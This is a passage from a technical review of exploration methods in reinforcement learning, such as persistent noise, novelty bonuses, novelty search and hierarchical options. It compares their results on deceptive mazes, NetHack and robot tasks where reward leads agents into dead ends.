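Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, make the noise depend on the agent's state. The agent draws a random function that assigns a deviation to each state, uses it for $n$ steps and then draws a new one. An agent pressed against a wall stays in nearly the same state, so the noise pushes it in nearly the same direction until the next draw. This may carry it along the wall if $n is large enough and the noise is strong enough compared with the policy's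 tendency to push forward.

The method works with PPO, where the choice of $n$ was crucial in tests on a simulated walker. If $n$ is too large, the agent tries too few deviations in an episode, and if $n$ is close to 1, the noise is as jerky as before. The method's main benefit is smoother movement. On a real robot with a flexible neck, Raffin and colleagues had to stop training with ordinary noise because it was damaging the tendons, but training with the state-dependent noise worked. Neither the robot task nor their simulated walking tasks had a dead end to escape.

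Later results with off-policy methods also show modest gains. López, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL*, measured how babies' movements become more persistent with age and copied the pattern by raising $\beta$ from 0.7 to 0.9 during training. Across 12 tasks, four of them mazes, their agents learned faster than matched agents with white noise in 56% of runs, a statistically significant improvement on the 50% expected by chance. Red noise, which had been best for PPO's point robot in the U-shaped maze, was among the worst choices overall. In a simpler simulation of random movement inside a square, movement with white noise stayed too close to the centre and movement with red noise tended to get stuck at the edges, so the right amount of persistence depends on the size of the space.

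Repeating noise also takes little memory and computation. *FlashSAC* (2026), an off-policy method for robots trained in many simulations at once, holds each noise value for a random number of steps because generating coloured noise separately for every simulation would take too much of both. But *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that drawing the number of repeats from a fixed distribution was ineffective in complex tasks, especially those involving contact between objects. Agents explored more broadly and finished with higher returns when the number depended on how unfamiliar the current state was.

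## Do rewards for novelty lead the agent round the barrier?

Persistent noise carries an agent farther than independent random steps, but it doesn't steer the agent away from places it has already visited. A novelty reward encourages the agent to go somewhere unfamiliar. Some methods add a bonus for each rarely visited state, while others compare a whole episode with earlier ones. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) calls such rewards intrinsic because they don't depend on the task.

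### A bonus for rarely visited states

The usual method adds the bonus to the task reward:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{new}}$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much novelty counts. In the simplest version, which Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use among others, the algorithm counts visits:

$$r_t^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

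Here $N(s_{t+1})$ is the number of times the agent has visited the new state during training. The agent receives a novelty reward of 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth.

In the two-route example, an untrained agent averages −7.72 when it sets out for the opening and gets −1 at the wall, so the bonus has to make up 6.72. Suppose an attempt passes through 50 states, and the agent has visited each of them about $n$ times after $n$ attempts. The total bonus is then about $50\beta/\sqrt{n}$. If we ignore discounting and the smaller bonus on the short walk to the wall, setting out is the better choice as long as

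$$\frac{50\beta}{\sqrt n} > 7 - 9q^5$$

where $q$ is again the agent's accuracy at each of the five choices. With a weight of 0.2, the first attempt earns a bonus of 10, so even a failed detour returns −8 + 10 = +2 and beats the wall. By the third attempt the bonus has dropped to 5.8, which is no longer enough. The table shows how many attempts the bonus supports at different levels of skill.

| Weight $\beta$ | 50% accuracy | 80% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
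| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 35 |
| 1 | 55 | 152 | 880 |
| 5 | 1,400 | 3,800 | 22,000 |

An untrained agent completes the detour in about one in 32 attempts. With a weight of 0.2, the bonus fades before the agent is likely to have succeeded once, and the agent returns to the wall because of the task reward. With a weight of 1, the agent should succeed about twice in its first 55 attempts, but it must reach 80% accuracy within about 150 attempts for the detour to remain worthwhile. A weight of 5 leaves plenty of time to practise, but each unvisited state is then worth 5 points, so two in a side passage earn 10 points, more than the nine-point difference between a successful detour and a failed one.

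*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people usually tune this weight by hand and then keep it fixed, although it can strongly affect learning and its best value may change during training.

Another option is to count only the visits in the current episode. The bonus then never fades, because every state is new again when the next episode starts. If the walk to the wall passes through eight states and the detour through 50, a weight of 0.16 is enough to make up the 6.72 points permanently. But the agent could earn more reward by avoiding the goal if it can find more than 56 extra new states before time runs out. According to Kayal and colleagues' review of earlier work, bonuses based on the current episode matter more than lifetime ones when the layout changes every episode, while lifetime bonuses tend to work when the layouts have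 more in common.

### When no two states are alike

Counting works poorly when the agent sees camera images, because it almost never gets exactly the same image twice. One fix, SimHash, converts each image to a short code so that similar images share a count. Other methods train a neural network and use its errors to measure novelty.

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) rewards the agent for transitions it can't yet predict. An encoder $\phi$ turns each observation into a list of features. A second network guesses which action the agent took from the features before and after it, and this trains the encoder to keep whatever the agent's actions affect and drop the rest. A third network, $f$, predicts the next features, and its error is the bonus:

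$$r_t^{\text{new}} = \lVert f(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

In a maze, this bonus may disappear too early. A network that has learned how the view changes when the agent steps forward may predict the same change correctly in a corridor the agent has never entered. That could be one reason PPO with a curiosity module found the goal in only three of ten runs across Trott and colleagues' two mazes.

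Random network distillation (RND) doesn't predict transitions. It uses a network $g$ with random weights that never change, and trains a second network, $\hat g$, to give the same output as $g$ on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining difference:

$$r_t^{\text{new}} = \lVert \hat g(s_{t+1}) - g(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The difference is usually large for unfamiliar states because $\hat g$ has not been trained on them. How quickly the difference shrinks depends on how fast $\hat g$ learns. Suppose the total bonus for a detour starts at 50 and halves every ten attempts. The bonus falls below 6.72 after 29 attempts, and making its weight five times as large would add about 23 more. With a count-based bonus, the same increase multiplies the number of attempts by 25.

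*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) describes two later methods that combine these ideas. Never Give Up multiplies novelty within the episode by a lifetime factor from RND, and was the first algorithm to score in the Atari game *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-designed features. E3B extends visit counts to continuous spaces.

### Which bonus works best?

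Recent comparisons disagree about which novelty bonus works best. Kayal and colleagues found that visit counts led to the best exploration of MiniGrid's small grid worlds when the agent received a compact description of the grid. With images, counts did much worse and a reward for entropy held up better. In *ARM-FM* (2025), ICM beat RND and a third bonus on MiniGrid tasks where the agent needs a key to open a door. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) compared PPO with no bonus, with counts and with RND, and RND did best. The ranking evidently depends on the task and on what the agent observes, and probably also on how carefully the researchers tuned each bonus.

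Most of these tasks also reward the agent only for finishing. Until the agent first succeeds, the bonus is the only reward it receives, whereas at the wall the bonus has to outweigh a loss of 6.72 points. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a bonus can overcome a misleading reward.

Relying on a bonus that worked elsewhere may also be risky. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used an automatic search to combine four generic drives into a reward for PPO. On a task outside the search, PPO did better with this reward than with the task reward alone or with a bonus for novelty within the episode. But learning collapsed in an environment with a reset action, which the search had never included, and the agent did worse than PPO without any bonus.

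### Noise and distraction

Rewards for novelty can draw an agent to random events, because these can keep looking new. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves this for a count-based bonus in a small example. The agent can either inspect something informative, which yields at most two different observations, or run a display that keeps producing new labels. If the agent has at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection. Bonuses for surprise have a similar flaw, because expected surprise is highest for outcomes that nobody can predict. In another example, which has three states, every optimal policy goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. A flickering screen beside the wall could therefore keep a novelty-seeking agent there as effectively as the distance reward does.

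ICM's encoder should ignore flicker that the agent can't influence. It would help less with a screen that shows a random picture whenever the agent presses a button, because the agent's action causes that change.

The agent may also come to prefer novelty to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points to a correction called PBIM, which converts a novelty bonus into potential-based form so that the best policy stays the same. This correction may also take away much of the bonus's benefit for the agent at the wall, because potential-based rewards don't remove local optima.

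### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley took a more radical approach, called novelty search, which ignores the task reward during the search. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, explain how it works for a robot in a maze with dead ends. The search tests a population of neural networks, each of which controls the robot for one episode. It describes each network's behaviour by the robot's final position, and scores that position by its average distance from the $k$ most similar ones so far:

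$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \operatorname{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new final position and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are its nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of past behaviours. Randomly altered copies of the networks with the highest novelty scores form the next generation. The researchers record which network did best at the task, but this does not influence the search.

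Suppose the archive contains only episodes that ended at the wall. Another episode that ends there scores 0, while a failed detour that ends 7.5 metres away scores 7.5. The return of −8 no longer affects the score. Once enough failed detours have ended in the same place, ending there also scores close to 0, and the search favours networks that end elsewhere.

However, novelty search gives no extra reward for reaching the goal. In this example the goal is only a metre from the foot of the wall, so reaching it scores just 1 at first, much less than getting lost. The search will probably reach it only after covering more distant places. Covering those places first is feasible in a maze because a huge number of different networks lead to the same few final positions.

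Deceptive mazes are still a standard test for these methods, as in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026).

### The Image Hard Maze

*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested novelty search on networks with more than four million parameters. In its Image Hard Maze, a wheeled robot has 400 steps to reach a goal, and its network receives an 84-by-84-pixel image of the whole maze from above. The reward increases as the robot's straight-line distance to the goal decreases, which draws the robot into dead ends. The robot can't slide along a wall it has run into.

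A genetic algorithm trained the networks, testing about 20,000 per generation and making randomly altered copies of the best 61. One version selected networks by reward and the other by novelty. Over ten runs of each, the reward version got stuck in a dead end labelled Trap 2, while the novelty version explored the whole maze and found the goal. The versions differed only in how they chose which networks to copy, so the experiment isolates the effect of novelty unusually well.

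Three other methods that followed the reward also failed. Deep Q-learning ended up in Trap 2. A2C, a policy-gradient method related to PPO, often visited Trap 2 early in training but settled in another part of the maze. An evolution strategy, which estimates a gradient by averaging over thousands of randomly altered copies of one network, stalled before a narrow passage near the start in eight of ten runs. In the other two, it got through and ended up in Trap 2. Such and colleagues suggest that it stalled because it improves the average reward of all the copies, and if most of them crash in the passage, the average falls even when a few get farther. The detour in the two-route example is unattractive for the same reason.

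Such and colleagues didn't give A2C or Q-learning a novelty bonus, so their results don't show whether evolution is better than policy gradients at using novelty.

### Deceptive and sparse rewards in the same maze

Segal and Sipper (2022), in *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution*, tested two rewards in the same maze. Heading straight for the exit leads the agent into a pocket, and it has to back out to get round. The deceptive reward subtracts the agent's distance from the exit at every step and adds 10,000 when it reaches the exit. The sparse reward subtracts 1 per step until the agent gets out or 500 steps have passed. They ran each method 40 times.

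The genetic algorithm that selects by reward did much worse with the deceptive reward. Novelty search did equally well with both rewards, as expected, because it doesn't use them. With the deceptive reward, a network that leaves the pocket but doesn't go on towards the exit scores worse than one that stays, so the genetic algorithm discards it. One random change therefore has to produce both parts of the route. In novelty search, getting round the corner already counts as an improvement, and later generations can build on it.

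Novelty search was bad at refining a route once it had found one, because reaching the exit a second time is no longer new. Segal and Sipper therefore combined the two methods. Part of each generation comes from the most novel networks and the rest from the most successful, and the novel share grows whenever the best reward stops improving. With the deceptive reward, this combination took slightly longer than novelty search to find the exit, but then found better solutions than either method alone.

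### Adding novelty to the reward

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier tested a similar idea on a simulated humanoid. It earns reward for moving in one direction, and a three-sided enclosure stands directly in its path. Their adaptive method scores each altered copy of the network by

$$w \cdot \text{reward} + (1 - w)\cdot \text{novelty}$$

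after converting both quantities to ranks, so that their scales match. The weight $w$ starts at 1. It falls by 0.05 whenever 50 generations pass without a new best result, and rises again after an improvement. The search therefore follows the reward until it gets stuck and then looks for novelty. The table gives median scores over ten runs. The task without the trap uses a different reward, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the last column.

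| What the evolution strategy follows | Without the trap | With the trap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward only | 8,099 | 5.3 |
| Novelty only | 6,011 | 16.5 |
| Equal mix | 6,757 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive mix | 7,923 | 37.1 |

With reward alone, the humanoid got stuck in the enclosure in every run. Without the enclosure, novelty slowed learning, but the adaptive mix avoided nearly all of this slowdown. But it can react too slowly. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent gets stuck shooting fish at the bottom of the sea and never comes up for air. The adaptive mix stayed stuck this way for all 200 generations because its weighting of reward and novelty had barely changed. When Conti and colleagues let the weighting change every ten generations, the adaptive mix did as well as the equal mix.

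### Keeping the best of each kind

*Quality-diversity* methods search for a collection of policies that behave differently and each do well. The best known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells, for example by final position, and keeps the highest-scoring policy in each cell. It can keep a poor attempt at the detour because it compares that policy only with others that end up nearby, and further changes can turn it into a good one.

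*Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Pierrot, Flajolet and colleagues, 2020) replaced the random changes with policy gradients. Its method, QD-PG, updates half of the selected policies to increase the task reward and the other half to reach states far from those in an archive. QD-PG builds on TD3, an off-policy algorithm.

They tested it on a point maze, an ant maze and an "ant trap", where a four-legged robot starts in front of a dead end and earns reward for running forward. The columns show returns for the point maze and the trap, and minus the closest distance to the goal for the ant maze. Higher is better in all three. Each method had five runs.

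| Method | Point maze | Ant maze | Ant trap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QD-PG | −24 | −1 | 1,540 |
| Task and diversity rewards added together | −24 | −33 | 1,013 |
| Diversity updates only | −36 | −59 | 1,014 |
| Task updates only | −128 | −59 | 1,139 |
| TD3 | −129 | −35 | 1,131 |
| SAC | −126 | −26 | 1,075 |
| RND | −102 | −31 | 1,014 |

The second row matters most for PPO, because people usually give PPO a novelty bonus in the same way, by adding the two rewards. Adding them worked in the point maze but not in the harder tasks. Pierrot and colleagues suspect the two rewards pull the policy in opposite directions and cancel out. Go-Explore also keeps the two aims separate, by searching for new states first and improving performance afterwards. The paper's text says RND solved the point maze, but RND's average return there was much closer to that of the stuck agents than to QD-PG's.

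QD-PG needed 84 million steps to reach the goal in the ant maze, compared with 21 billion for Conti and colleagues' adaptive method, although QD-PG sometimes had trouble starting to learn.

*Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients* (Lim, Flageat and Cully, 2022) used the same three kinds of task, with 15 runs per method. In the point maze, TD3 and SAC again finished at about −126, so that dead end is easy to reproduce. MAP-Elites reached −25, and a version of it with policy-gradient updates reached −24, although the same version had scored −126 in Pierrot and colleagues' tests. Details such as the training budget matter, so one paper's results are not enough to rank these methods.

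Novelty alone did badly in Lim and colleagues' ant trap. An evolution strategy that followed only novelty covered about ten times as much ground as one that followed only reward. It found ways around the trap but didn't learn to run fast, and its best return was −13, compared with 201 for the reward-only strategy.

### How much does the description give away?

All these successes depend on a person deciding which differences in behaviour count. Describing a behaviour by its final position builds in the knowledge that location matters and posture doesn't. A maze ten metres square has 1,600 possible final positions at a resolution of 25 centimetres. If the description also recorded the angles of a robot's eight joints, with ten settings for each, there would be 160 billion combinations, and almost all the novelty would come from new poses rather than new locations.

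Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that novelty search gets lost when the space of behaviours has no such limits. They let a person pick promising behaviours from the screen and run novelty search between selections. This solved their mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone, but a person has to watch the search.

Searching for novelty can solve a maze in few trials if novelty is measured by a suitable feature, such as where the agent ends up. In *BEACON*, Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson (2024) use a statistical model to predict each controller's final position, then test the controller whose predicted position is farthest from those already seen. In a large point maze, this method reached the goal in all 20 runs, with at most a few hundred trials per run. No other method tested reached it in every run, including a similar one that searched for higher reward. However, the controller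 had only eight adjustable numbers, and this kind of model would be hard to apply to a neural network with thousands or millions.

Conti and colleagues see the choice of description as a useful way to add knowledge about the task, but they found that it doesn't always have to be made carefully. For Atari games they used the contents of the console's memory, which nobody had designed for this purpose. The equal mix of reward and novelty still beat reward alone in all five games where the reward-only search had settled too early. In a maze, recording the final position takes far less knowledge than a shortest-path reward, because it doesn't require a map.

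Conti and colleagues expected novelty search to be fairly easy to combine with policy gradients. Sibling Rivalry can be read as a small version of this combination, because the distance from the other sibling's final position is the novelty score for an archive of one episode.

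## Why do hierarchical agents sometimes find the way round?

A hierarchical agent has fewer decisions to get right on its way round the wall, because each choice by its higher-level policy, the *controller*, lasts for several steps. A novelty reward works differently, by changing the reward the agent gets for leaving the wall.

Some controllers choose from a list of options, such as "follow the wall to the left until it stops". Others output a subgoal, such as a point two metres to the left, and one lower-level policy learns to reach whatever subgoal it receives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that some skills, such as driving in a circle, don't consist of reaching a target. It adds that an agent with options can match the best flat policy, but a subgoal-setting agent may do worse because each level learns to meet its own local goal.

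### One choice instead of five

In the two-route example, the agent gets −1 at the wall, +1 for a completed detour and −8 for a failed one, and the detour takes five correct choices. Suppose the agent already has reliable skills that each cover several of those choices, and an untrained controller picks randomly between two skills at each decision.

| Decisions after setting out | Detours completed | Average return of setting out |
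| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3% | −7.72 |
| 2 | 25% | −5.75 |
| 1 | 50% | −3.50 |
| 0 | 100% | +1.00 |

In the last row, one skill covers the whole detour, so the controller only has to decide to set out. Setting out earns more reward than heading for the wall from the first episode, so an ordinary policy gradient will reinforce it. If the controller still has one or two decisions to make after setting out, it earns more at the wall while untrained, but the detour becomes the better choice at 78% or 88% accuracy, respectively, instead of 95%.

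The table applies to skills that have already been trained. If a skill has to learn the five choices itself, it completes the detour with probability $q^5$, and the controller faces the same unfavourable comparison as a flat agent. A controller that follows the task reward will then stop calling the skill before it becomes reliable. This is roughly what happened in Trott and colleagues' ant maze, where a controller chose target points and still couldn't get past the wall.

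A skill is easier to learn when it has its own reward. If the agent is rewarded for moving left, it can learn that skill even from a failed detour, and it can practise it in other parts of the maze.

The hierarchy can also create its own local optimum. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* calls the result of its learning method *recursive optimality*, meaning that each skill is locally optimal given the skills it calls, but the whole agent might do better if one skill did its own job less well. Suppose a skill for leaving a room always takes the nearest door, which is three metres away and 12 metres from the goal. Another door is five metres away but only six metres from the goal. The route through the second door is four metres shorter, but the agent will never find it by practising leaving the room quickly.

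### Taking a hierarchy apart

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to find out which part of a hierarchy makes it effective. They used four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot has to reach the end of a U-shaped corridor in AntMaze, push a block aside to reach its target in AntPush, and push a small block to a given place in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze. They tested each method in five runs of 10 million steps.

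The main hierarchical method in the experiments was HIRO, whose controller sets a new target position every ten steps. The experiments also included a variant of HIRO and a method with options. Hierarchical agents could do well on the tasks tested, while flat agents made almost no progress.

Nachum and colleagues considered four explanations:

- **Training over longer stretches.** If each decision lasts ten steps, an episode contains a tenth as many decisions, so information about a late reward reaches the early decisions sooner.
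- **Exploring over longer stretches.** A random target holds for ten steps, so the agent's random movements don't cancel out as quickly.
- **Training on meaningful actions.** It may be easier to learn the value of moving two metres left than the value of turning a joint.
- **Exploring with meaningful actions.** Randomness goes into where the robot travels, not how it bends its legs.

The last explanation fits the earlier finding that persistent noise helped a point robot in mazes but not an ant.

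HIRO normally uses a ten-step interval for both training and exploring, but Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. Training over more than one step was crucial in AntMaze and AntPush, but beyond that the length hardly mattered. Holding each target for longer while exploring had no visible effect in AntMaze and tended to help in the other three tasks. Even a controller that set a new target at every step often made real progress, so holding targets for longer can't be the whole explanation.

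They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It drew 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from the hierarchical agent's. On three of the tasks it did about as well as the hierarchical agent, provided it learned from rewards summed over several steps (three worked best). A flat agent with the same summed rewards but none of the hierarchical agent's data still failed. So the flat network could learn the behaviour but had lacked the right experience.

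The exception was AntMaze, where the shadow agent did slightly worse than the hierarchical one. AntMaze is the only one of the four tasks that consists purely of walking round a fixed barrier, so hierarchy may help an agent stuck at a wall a little beyond providing better data.

If hierarchy helps mostly by producing good data, a flat agent should be able to get that data more simply. Nachum and colleagues tested two ways to do this. In *Explore & Exploit*, one flat agent learns the task and another learns to reach randomly drawn target positions. Every few steps, the program picks which of them acts next, choosing the second agent 20% of the time. In *Switching Ensemble*, five flat agents all learn the task and take turns at random. Both methods came close to the hierarchical agent's performance, including in AntMaze, except that Explore & Exploit fell short in AntBlockMaze and Switching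 Ensemble fell short in AntPush.

Switching Ensemble has no controller, no subgoals and no reward other than the task reward. Its success is the best evidence in the study that an agent can get round a barrier without a hierarchy, by exploring in longer, more varied stretches.

However, these agents learned with TD3, which is off-policy and can use another agent's data directly. PPO would need to correct for the difference between the policies if another agent supplied 30% of its batch or took over every few steps, so these results are only indirect evidence about PPO.

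*Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared flat PPO with a hierarchical version, HiPPO, which learned faster and performed better by the end of training. HiPPO also beat flat PPO with each action repeated for several steps, so repeating actions alone didn't explain the gain. But HiPPO performed poorly when its controller made a new choice at every step, so keeping each choice for several steps mattered too.

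### Options with their own rewards

Henaff and colleagues built a hierarchical agent, SOL (for Scalable Option Learning), that trains with PPO on as much data as large flat agents use. A designer gives each option a reward function, and training proceeds as follows:

1. The controller picks an option and how long to run it: 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 steps.
2. The option's policy acts for that many steps and collects its own reward.
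3. The controller receives the sum of the task rewards from those steps.
4. PPO updates the controller and the options together. They share one network.

An option usually stops long before the episode ends, so its return is incomplete. SOL adds up the option's rewards until it stops and then uses the critic's estimate of what the option would have earned if it had continued:

$$r^{\omega}_t + \gamma\, r^{\omega}_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}\, r^{\omega}_{t+n-1} + \gamma^{n}\, \hat V^{\omega}(s_{t+n})$$

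Here $\omega$ is the option, $r^{\omega}_t$ its reward at step $t$, $n$ the number of steps it has left and $\hat V^{\omega}$ the critic's estimate. The option's return doesn't depend on what the controller does next. So at the wall, a "move left" option gets full credit for moving left even if the detour fails later. The controller still affects which states the option is trained in.

SOL processes about 43,000 steps per second, which is 86% of the speed of a comparable flat agent and 35 to 580 times the speed of four earlier hierarchical systems. Henaff and colleagues could therefore check whether flat agents would catch up with enough data.

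SOL was compared with three other kinds of agent. The first was flat and learned from the task reward alone. The second was also flat, but learned from a weighted sum of the task reward and the options' rewards. The third was hierarchical and used HiPPO's method, which trains both levels on the task reward.

In the task with gold and a staircase, where the other agents got stuck, SOL came close to the maximum of 28 points. The best plan is to collect gold for 16 steps and then walk 24 steps to the stairs, which uses up the 40-step limit. An agent that turns back at that point but wastes a step gets 8 points, whereas one that only collects gold gets 20. Turning back is therefore worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 60% of the time, which requires about 98% accuracy at each of the 24 steps. SOL's controller needs to make only two decisions, choosing the gold option for 16 steps and then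 the stairs option for 32 or more. Once both options work, an untrained controller picks this plan about once in 85 episodes.

In the zombie task, SOL kept improving long after the others had levelled off.

The largest test was NetHack, a game in which the player descends through dozens of dungeon levels, fighting monsters and finding food. Each method had five runs of 30 billion steps, each lasting about two weeks. SOL had one option for raising the game score and one for regaining health. It clearly outscored the other three agents, which scored about the same, and its score was still rising at the end. The health reward didn't help the flat agent, probably because fighting and exploring both reduce health, so the reward discourages them. SOL's controller called the health option mostly when health was low or the character was still weak.

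In the G-shaped maze, SOL had five options: one for the task reward and one for speed in each of four directions. It reached the goal in roughly 70% of episodes, while the agent using HiPPO's method and the flat agents stayed at zero. MOC, an earlier hierarchical method that also learns from the task reward alone, solved the U-shaped maze but failed in the G-shaped one.

Henaff and colleagues conclude that on problems like these, a hierarchy and useful option rewards work only when combined. Flat agents stayed in local optima even with the extra rewards, and hierarchical agents without those rewards did no better than flat ones.

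A person doesn't always have to write the option rewards. In another version of SOL, one option learns from the task reward and the others learn from rewards set by DIAYN, a skill-discovery method. DIAYN trains a classifier to guess from the current state which option is running, and rewards each option for being easy to recognise, so the options learn to visit different states. On the gold and zombie tasks, this version learned more slowly than the original but ended up about as good, and far better than the flat agent. Henaff and colleagues do not report testing it in the G-maze.

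### Did the flat agents get the same help?

In the G-maze, the flat agent received the same reward functions as SOL, but it couldn't use them in the same way. Without discounting, the total from a fixed reward for moving left depends only on how far left the agent finishes, whatever route it took. Rewards for moving left and right at the same speed cancel out if their weights are equal. The published settings list one weight for these rewards, with values from 0 to 10. If all four directions shared that weight, the flat agent effectively received no extra reward.

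Separate weights wouldn't have solved this, because the route goes one way first and the opposite way later. SOL can change which reward it follows along the route, which is an advantage of the hierarchy. But the comparison doesn't show that every flat agent would fail in this maze, because Henaff and colleagues didn't test a flat agent with a novelty reward or with Sibling Rivalry, which got flat PPO through Trott and colleagues' point maze.

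The tuning wasn't quite equal either. Henaff and colleagues tried several reward weights for the flat agents and several strengths of the entropy bonus for the controllers, but list no search over the flat agents' entropy weight. That omission probably made little difference in the G-maze, where SOL ended up using no extra entropy for its controller. SOL's network is only 3% larger than the flat one in NetHack, so size doesn't explain its lead there.

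Whether the agents have equal knowledge is a bigger problem in *On the Complexity of Exploration in Goal-Driven Navigation* (Al-Shedivat, Lee and colleagues, 2018). Its EscapeRoom grids contain up to four rooms, and the agent has to find keys and open doors of matching colours to reach the exit. The researchers trained four PPO agents for 10 million steps, with five runs each. The table shows average success rates for three layouts in which the keys and doors have to be used in sequence.

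| Agent | 1 key and door | 2 keys and doors | 3 keys and doors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat, reward at the exit only | 56% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Flat, plus a reward for each key and door | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Flat, told its current subgoal | 23% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 75% | 61% | 19% |

The hierarchical agent far outperformed the flat agents, but its controller was a fixed program that already had a graph of which key opens which door and what lies behind it. The only part that learned was a single policy, which saw its current subgoal and received a reward for reaching it. One flat agent was given the subgoals but no reward for reaching them, and another was given the rewards but not told which subgoal came next. No flat agent had both, and one that did would have been almost the same program as the hierarchical agent.

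The discount factor of 0.9 also put the flat agents at a disadvantage, because it reduced a reward 50 steps away to about 0.5% of its value. An agent that learned only from the exit reward would have received almost no signal at the start of a long route, while the hierarchical agent's policy received a reward at every subgoal.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation with Congestion Estimation*, report an even larger gap. In a simulated home with a dead end between the start and the goal, their hierarchical robot reached the goal in 97 of 100 tests, while a PPO agent never did. But that PPO agent was a lower-level controller running without the subgoals it would normally receive. The hierarchical robot's higher level had learned from rewards for progress along the shortest path on a map, and it remembered its last few views. Gao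 and colleagues also trained the higher level with straight-line and sparse rewards, but it learned to get through doorways and round obstacles best with the shortest-path reward. The result therefore supports that reward at least as much as hierarchy.

### A barrier without a misleading reward

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) compares PPO with option-critic, a method that learns its options from the task reward. A simulated robot had to find a goal in three mazes, with five runs per method. Convergence time is the number of steps before the route stopped improving, and path length is the number of actions on the final route.

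| Maze | PPO, convergence | Options, convergence | PPO, path | Options, path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several small obstacles | 49,000 | 45,000 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| One large obstacle before the goal | 69,000 | 42,000 | 24.2 | 30.2 |
| Four rooms | 459,000 | 175,000 | 29.4 | 31.8 |

In the four-room maze, PPO needed more than twice as many steps but found a route of about the same length. In the maze with one large obstacle, the robot had to move away from the goal to get round, and PPO still found the shorter route of the two. PPO probably avoided getting stuck because of how the reward was set up. The robot received a reward at the goal, a large penalty for hitting a wall and a small penalty for every other step, so the reward didn't encourage it to move towards the obstacle. These results show that options can speed up a search, but not that they help an agent escape a misleading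 reward.

PPO failed to converge when it explored only through its own policy's randomness, so Johnson and Weitzenfeld added random actions that became rarer during training. They also tried four network sizes for PPO and used the fastest.

But the two methods also differ in how much they reuse past experience. Option-critic kept its last 10,000 steps in memory and learned from them repeatedly, while PPO discards each batch after a few passes. According to Nachum and colleagues, Jong, Hester and Stone found in 2008 that most of the benefits of options that didn't come from exploration came from this kind of reuse. A flat agent with the same memory did just as well.

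Johnson and Weitzenfeld's own measurements also cast doubt on whether long options were responsible. They varied a setting that discourages options from ending. The agent learned fastest, in about 92,000 steps, when its options lasted barely more than one step on average. When they lasted about 17 steps, it needed about 422,000 steps to learn. With subgoals placed by hand at the doorways, the agent took twice as long to converge as when it found its own, and its routes were about ten steps longer. They suggest that the automatic method did better because it tried more options in each state, and not necessarily because its subgoals were better.

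### Better exploration, or better subgoals?

Some of the researchers who built SOL later tested why such agents do well. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) let the controller mix several rewards (for example, mostly exploring with some attention to food) instead of choosing one. They trained agents on NetHack for 40 billion steps, with a task reward for uncovering new parts of the dungeon. The new agent, HBS, learned more slowly than SOL and flat PPO at first, but overtook them at around 5 billion steps and finished ahead.

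Matthews and colleagues infer that the benefit of hierarchy comes from exploration. They tested another common explanation, that the controller can plan further ahead because it makes fewer decisions, by changing how strongly the controller discounts later rewards. This made little difference. Even with a discount factor near 0.99, HBS outperformed flat PPO at 0.9995, a setting at which rewards 1,000 steps away keep about 61% of their value. The experiment rules out that explanation, but it doesn't measure exploration directly.

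NetHack also has a version of this detour. The entrance to a side branch called the Gnomish Mines is on one of the dungeon's early levels, and an agent that descends past it has to climb back up to enter. Flat PPO visited the Mines in fewer than half of its episodes, probably because it always descended. It visited them far more often when it was also rewarded for going up a level, so an extra reward can sometimes teach a flat agent to turn back. Even with that reward, it rarely reached the Oracle, a landmark deeper in the main dungeon, while HBS often reached both the Mines and the Oracle.

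The flat agent's tuning was again incomplete. Matthews and colleagues tried only each extra reward alone and all of them together, because testing every combination would have taken 81 settings with five runs each. They describe HBS as a way to automate this search and to change the mix of rewards during an episode.

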